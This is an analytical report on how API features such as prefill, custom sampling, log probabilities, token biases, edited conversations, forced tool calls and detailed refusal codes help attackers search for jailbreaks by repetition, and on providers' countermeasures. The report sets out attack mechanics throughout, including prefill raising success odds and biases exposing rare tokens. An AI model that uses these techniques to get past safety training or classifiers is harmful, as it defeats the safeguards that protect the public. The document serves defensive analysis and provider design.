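| Custom temperature, custom top-p and log probabilities | GPT-6 Astra | September | None in the changelog |

Distillation is the only misuse among these reasons, though some of the changes make it harder to get harmful answers through repeated attempts.

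### Temperature and several replies per request

Custom sampling settings let an attacker look for values that raise p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Top-p and top-k also determine which replies are possible, as in Lin and colleagues' tree searches.

If a provider fixes the sampling settings, attackers can't adjust them, but the model's replies still vary. An error message in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that one GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1. The model still draws each reply at random at that temperature, so the restriction doesn't affect an attacker who planned to repeat a request at the default setting.

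Some models still allow custom values. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, more of these models now accept a custom temperature when the customer turns reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra has no such option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts custom values, although Anthropic warns that text produced with them may lack its watermark. Anthropic does not link this problem to the withdrawal of the settings from later models.

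An interface that returns several replies to one request makes repetition slightly cheaper, because the customer pays for the input only once. In the earlier example, 10,000 attempts on Claude Fable 5.2 cost $216. If each request returned ten replies, they would cost about $202. The attacker would also send only 1,000 requests, so a provider looking for repetition should count replies rather than requests. Token limits would slow the attack about as much as before, since the model would write just as many tokens.

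### Log probabilities and token biases

Log probabilities can show how close a failed attempt came. Suppose someone wants a model to name a medlar when asked for a fruit, and each fruit is a single token. One wording of the request has a 0.01% chance of producing "medlar" and another has a 0.1% chance. With 1,000 replies to each, the better wording still has a 37% chance of producing no medlars. If the interface gives the probability of "medlar", one request with each wording reveals the tenfold difference.

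The probability of the first token only roughly indicates whether a model will give a long harmful answer, because a reply can begin helpfully and still end in a refusal. But it can help an attacker choose between wordings, because safety training mostly affects how a reply begins.

Interfaces usually list only the most likely tokens, which would leave out a rare one. A token bias can bring it into view. This setting adds a number b to the raw score of a chosen token, and so changes its probability from P to

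P′ = P e^b / (1 − P + P e^b)

In the original fruit example, "apple" has a probability of 60%, "banana" 30% and "medlar" 4%. An interface that lists only the top two tokens leaves out "medlar". Giving "medlar" a bias of 3 raises its probability to 46%, which puts it at the top of the list. The customer knows the bias, so they can reverse the formula to recover the original 4%. A bias can also raise p directly by making a refusal opening less likely.

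In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that combining these two features could reveal part of a closed model. A language model calculates its raw token scores by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix. Because this list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores for different prompts follow a common pattern. With enough complete sets of scores, the researchers could work out the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google then restricted their interfaces to make the attack harder.

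Those changes were meant to protect the model from theft, but limits of this kind also make it harder to score failed attempts at a harmful request. A provider could keep both features and still stop customers from using the bias to learn more from the log probabilities, for instance by reporting the values from before the bias is applied. GPT-6 Astra goes further and provides no log probabilities. Without scores, an attacker can still get some feedback by comparing the replies.

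### The withdrawal of prefill

Prefill matters most to searches that need to continue from the middle of a reply, as most Markov chain methods do. It also helps with plain repeated sampling. In the earlier formula p = ab, a is the chance that a reply starts without a refusal, and b is the chance that such a reply turns harmful. An attacker who writes the opening raises a to 1, so p equals b.

Anthropic's guide to prefill in 2025, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, promoted the feature as a "unique ability" of Claude. Customers could write the first words of a reply to get a particular format, skip an introduction or keep a character consistent in role-play. By October 2025, Anthropic was telling customers that prefill did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

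Anthropic then dropped prefill entirely with Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026. Its *Prompting best practices* applies this to all 4.6 and later models, and explains that models are now capable enough that most uses no longer require prefill. Customers had used prefill to avoid unnecessary refusals, among other things. Anthropic now advises them to write a clear request instead, saying that Claude has become much better at refusing only when appropriate. To resume an interrupted reply, customers can quote its last words in a new message and ask the model to continue. The model writes the start of the new reply itself, so it can still refuse.

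Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 discusses prefill, or writing the start of the model's reply, as an attack. It describes prefill as a "more powerful" technique than inserting complete earlier replies and notes that prefill was no longer available to users. But it does not give prefill's strength as an attack as the reason for the withdrawal.

Older models still accept prefill, but their number is shrinking. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement at the end of November.

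### Making models withstand prefill

A provider could instead keep prefill and make the model refuse even after a harmful opening. The recovery training that Qi and colleagues tested in 2024 does this by lowering b. The next table shows the average number of attempts an attacker would need with a = 0.002 and the earlier values of b. It assumes that an opening written by the attacker works as well as one the model happens to produce.

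| Chance that a reply turns harmful after a compliant opening | With prefill | Without prefill |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 2 | 1,000 |
| b = 0.05, after further training | 20 | 10,000 |

Withdrawing prefill has the larger effect in this example, but it doesn't protect against an opening that the model produces by chance. Training makes both attacks ten times harder. Developers who publish their models' weights cannot withdraw prefill, so they have to rely on training or other changes to the model.

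In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) propose a method that needs no retraining. They measured two signals in a model's internal activations, one associated with refusal and the other with recognising harm. Both weakened as the model read a harmful prefill, but the refusal signal faded faster. By the end of the prefill, it could be as low as for a harmless request, while the harm signal was still detectable.

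Their program records both signals at the position just before the reply begins, before the prefill can affect them. If either is high enough, the program treats the request as risky and boosts the refusal signal whenever that signal falls below a target set by the first measurement, both during the prefill and as the model writes. Yang and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the success of short and long prefill attacks on four small models with public weights, while largely preserving answers to harmless requests and performance on mathematics problems.

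The provider of a closed model could use such a method because it has access to the activations. The method would offer no protection if the model failed to recognise the request as risky at the start, for example because of disguised wording. The two Qwen models in the study ran with reasoning turned off, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before every answer.

### Edited conversations and reasoning blocks

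Customers can still insert complete, made-up model replies earlier in a conversation. An attacker can use this to make it look as if the model has already agreed to help. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 resisted such insertions slightly better than Opus 4.5.

Models can sometimes tell that someone has inserted a reply. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues inserted replies that contradicted the models' usual preferences. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these as not its own, and it never identified its own replies as inserted. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning the inserted text. This suggests that some insertions fail even when the model does not object. However, the main test used harmless choices between two options, not dangerous requests.

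Since September 2026, Anthropic has also checked edits to conversations that contain the model's reasoning. Its interface returns this reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer sends back with each new message so that the model can use them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a customer who changed the text before a block could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Distillers could then train another model on that reasoning.

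The interface now compares the instructions, tools and messages before each reasoning block with those that were there when the model produced it. If anything has changed, the interface rejects the request. Customers can instead have it remove the affected blocks, and the model then answers without that reasoning. The check began with accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation among new accounts. Since November 9 it has covered every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

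The check probably does little to stop a search for harmful answers. An attacker can still edit earlier messages if they give up the reasoning that followed. The rules in Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* cover only changes before a block, so a customer should still be able to return to an earlier point and try a different next message.

On four of the newest Claude models, only the account that produced a block of hidden reasoning, or a linked account, can use that block. Anthropic says this rule helps protect private information in the reasoning if someone shares or leaks a conversation, and makes it harder for distillers to move their conversations to new accounts after a ban. An attacker who moved a long conversation to a new account partway through would also lose the hidden reasoning, but not the visible text.

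OpenAI changed how it preserves reasoning in edited conversations when it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Its changelog gives no reason.

### Forced tool calls and the amount of reasoning

A tool is a function in a developer's program, such as a weather lookup, that the model can call by writing inputs for it. A forced tool call requires the model to write those inputs instead of an ordinary reply. This could help an attacker in the same way as prefill, because the model cannot begin with its usual refusal.

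Anthropic says it ended forced tool calls on Fable 5.1 for quality reasons. The model always reasons before it answers, but a forced call would skip this step, and the model would write its reasoning into the tool's inputs instead. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also reject forced calls. Developers can still require the inputs to follow a fixed format, but the model decides whether to make the call.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when testers turned off extended thinking or set the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons, to "low". These settings can therefore raise p while making each attempt cheaper. Reasoning is now always on in Fable 5.2, but Anthropic still offers all five effort levels. If a low level also makes Fable 5.2 more compliant, a safety test run only at the default level could miss the increase in p.

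### What a refusal reveals

A refusal helps an attacker more if it explains why the request was blocked. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes how the interface returns a refusal code and names the policy area when a safety classifier stops a request. Anthropic first documented these details in May 2026 so that developers' programs could respond differently to different kinds of refusal. The areas then included cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic has since added others, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

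This information lets an attacker tell whether the classifier blocked the exchange or the model refused. If the classifier stops a reply partway through, the attacker also knows that the model had started to answer. A search could rank these outcomes and keep the inputs that got furthest, although a few categories give much less guidance than a numerical score.

Providers share some of this information with honest developers only to make refusals less disruptive. Anthropic offers to send a refused request automatically to another model, so a harmless request can still be answered. This also gives an attacker a second attempt against a model with different weaknesses, as in the browser test of Fable 5.1.

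Search also costs less when the provider doesn't charge for refused requests. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests refused before the model produced any output. If classifiers blocked 90% of the 10,000 attempts in the $216 example at that stage, the run would cost about $22. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for three categories, including biology, because it had measured few wrongful refusals in them. Charging for the input of the blocked requests would raise the total to about $36. The extra $14 is unlikely to deter anyone, but blocked requests also count toward rate limits.

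A model's reasoning could be more informative than its refusal, since it might show how close the model came to answering. Claude Fable 5 never returns its full reasoning, and it returns a summary only if the customer asks for one. A provider could also withhold the summary whenever the model refuses.

### Giving identical requests the same reply

A provider could remove the benefit of plain repetition by storing its first reply to each request and returning it to anyone who sends the same text again. If each newly generated reply has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, 10,000 identical attempts would then succeed 0.01% of the time instead of 63%. The prompt caching that providers already sell doesn't have this effect, because it saves the work of processing a long input but still generates a new reply.

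As with a deterministic filter, stored replies would stop offering protection if the attacker changed the text slightly each time, since every version would get a new reply. In Biroli's formula for N versions with M replies each, stored replies limit M to one, so they would not affect an attacker who was already using each version only once.

Hughes and colleagues' 2024 experiments at a temperature of zero came close to testing this design, and varied requests still worked. Storing replies would also remove the small variations that remain at temperature zero, but the results give little reason to expect much protection against varied requests.

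A provider could store one reply for a group of similar requests, which would limit what an attacker gains from minor rewording. But a small change can reverse a question's meaning, so some customers would get an answer to a question they had not asked. Sharing replies between customers could also expose private information. Keeping a separate store for each account would avoid that, but an attacker with 100 accounts could then get 100 replies to the same request.

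Stored replies would also preserve mistakes. If a harmful request got an answer the first time, everyone who sent the same text would receive that answer until the provider removed it. A harmless request could get stuck with a mistaken refusal that a second try would have corrected. Developers could no longer sample several replies and choose the best. The provider could limit these problems by storing a reply only after several refusals, but an attacker would still get a few tries with each wording of a request.

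### Costs to developers and safety researchers

Software that depends on a withdrawn feature can stop working when a customer changes models. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, users of the coding tool Cursor report that it failed on the new model because it still sent a temperature setting. One team had to move to another tool to use the model. A bug report on Google's developer forum describes conversations in the coding tool Antigravity that ran for several turns and then crashed with an error about prefill. The user lost 130 credits without getting a useful result.

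Many of the legitimate uses have replacements. Structured outputs, which force a reply to fit a specified format, can do much of what developers used prefill for. Adapting to the checks on reasoning blocks may take more work, because many programs shorten long conversations or insert reminders into earlier messages. Removing the affected blocks keeps these programs running, but it can greatly increase the output tokens developers pay for. Anthropic now offers its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools.

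A low temperature setting is harder to replace. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread explains that it helps a model choose its most likely answer when classifying or judging, instead of a random alternative. Without it, a developer may have to sample several times and take a majority vote, which costs more.

Safety researchers outside AI companies depend on many of the features that help attackers. Wang and colleagues note that studies of jailbreaks, alignment and ways of controlling untrusted models often rely on prefilled text. They also found that prefill can mislead researchers, because a model that notices the inserted text may behave differently. But removing prefill also removes a way to test how a model continues from a given opening. Without partial prefill, Anthropic's published audit of Opus 4.6 tested only complete inserted replies.

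Log probabilities let researchers measure the probability of rare replies without sampling them. If a one-token reply has a probability of 0.0001, an interface that reports log probabilities can provide that figure in one request. Estimating it to within about 10% by sampling would take around a million replies. An attacker who samples repeatedly needs only one success, so restricting log probabilities can hinder someone measuring the risk more than it hinders that attacker.

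Access for approved researchers could reduce this conflict. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to retired models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which it released before ending support for prefill. That would help with studies of older models, but current models may have different weaknesses. A similar programme for current models could offer prefill and log probabilities without adding them to the public interface, though it would have the same weaknesses as the trusted-access programmes for biology and cybersecurity.

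The case for restricting a feature depends on how much the feature adds to what an attacker can already do. Prefill can cut the number of attempts an attacker needs from a thousand to two, so restricting it could make a large difference, though many developers used it. Fixing the temperature at 1 leaves plain repetition as effective as before, but makes it harder for developers to get consistent answers and for researchers to repeat their tests.
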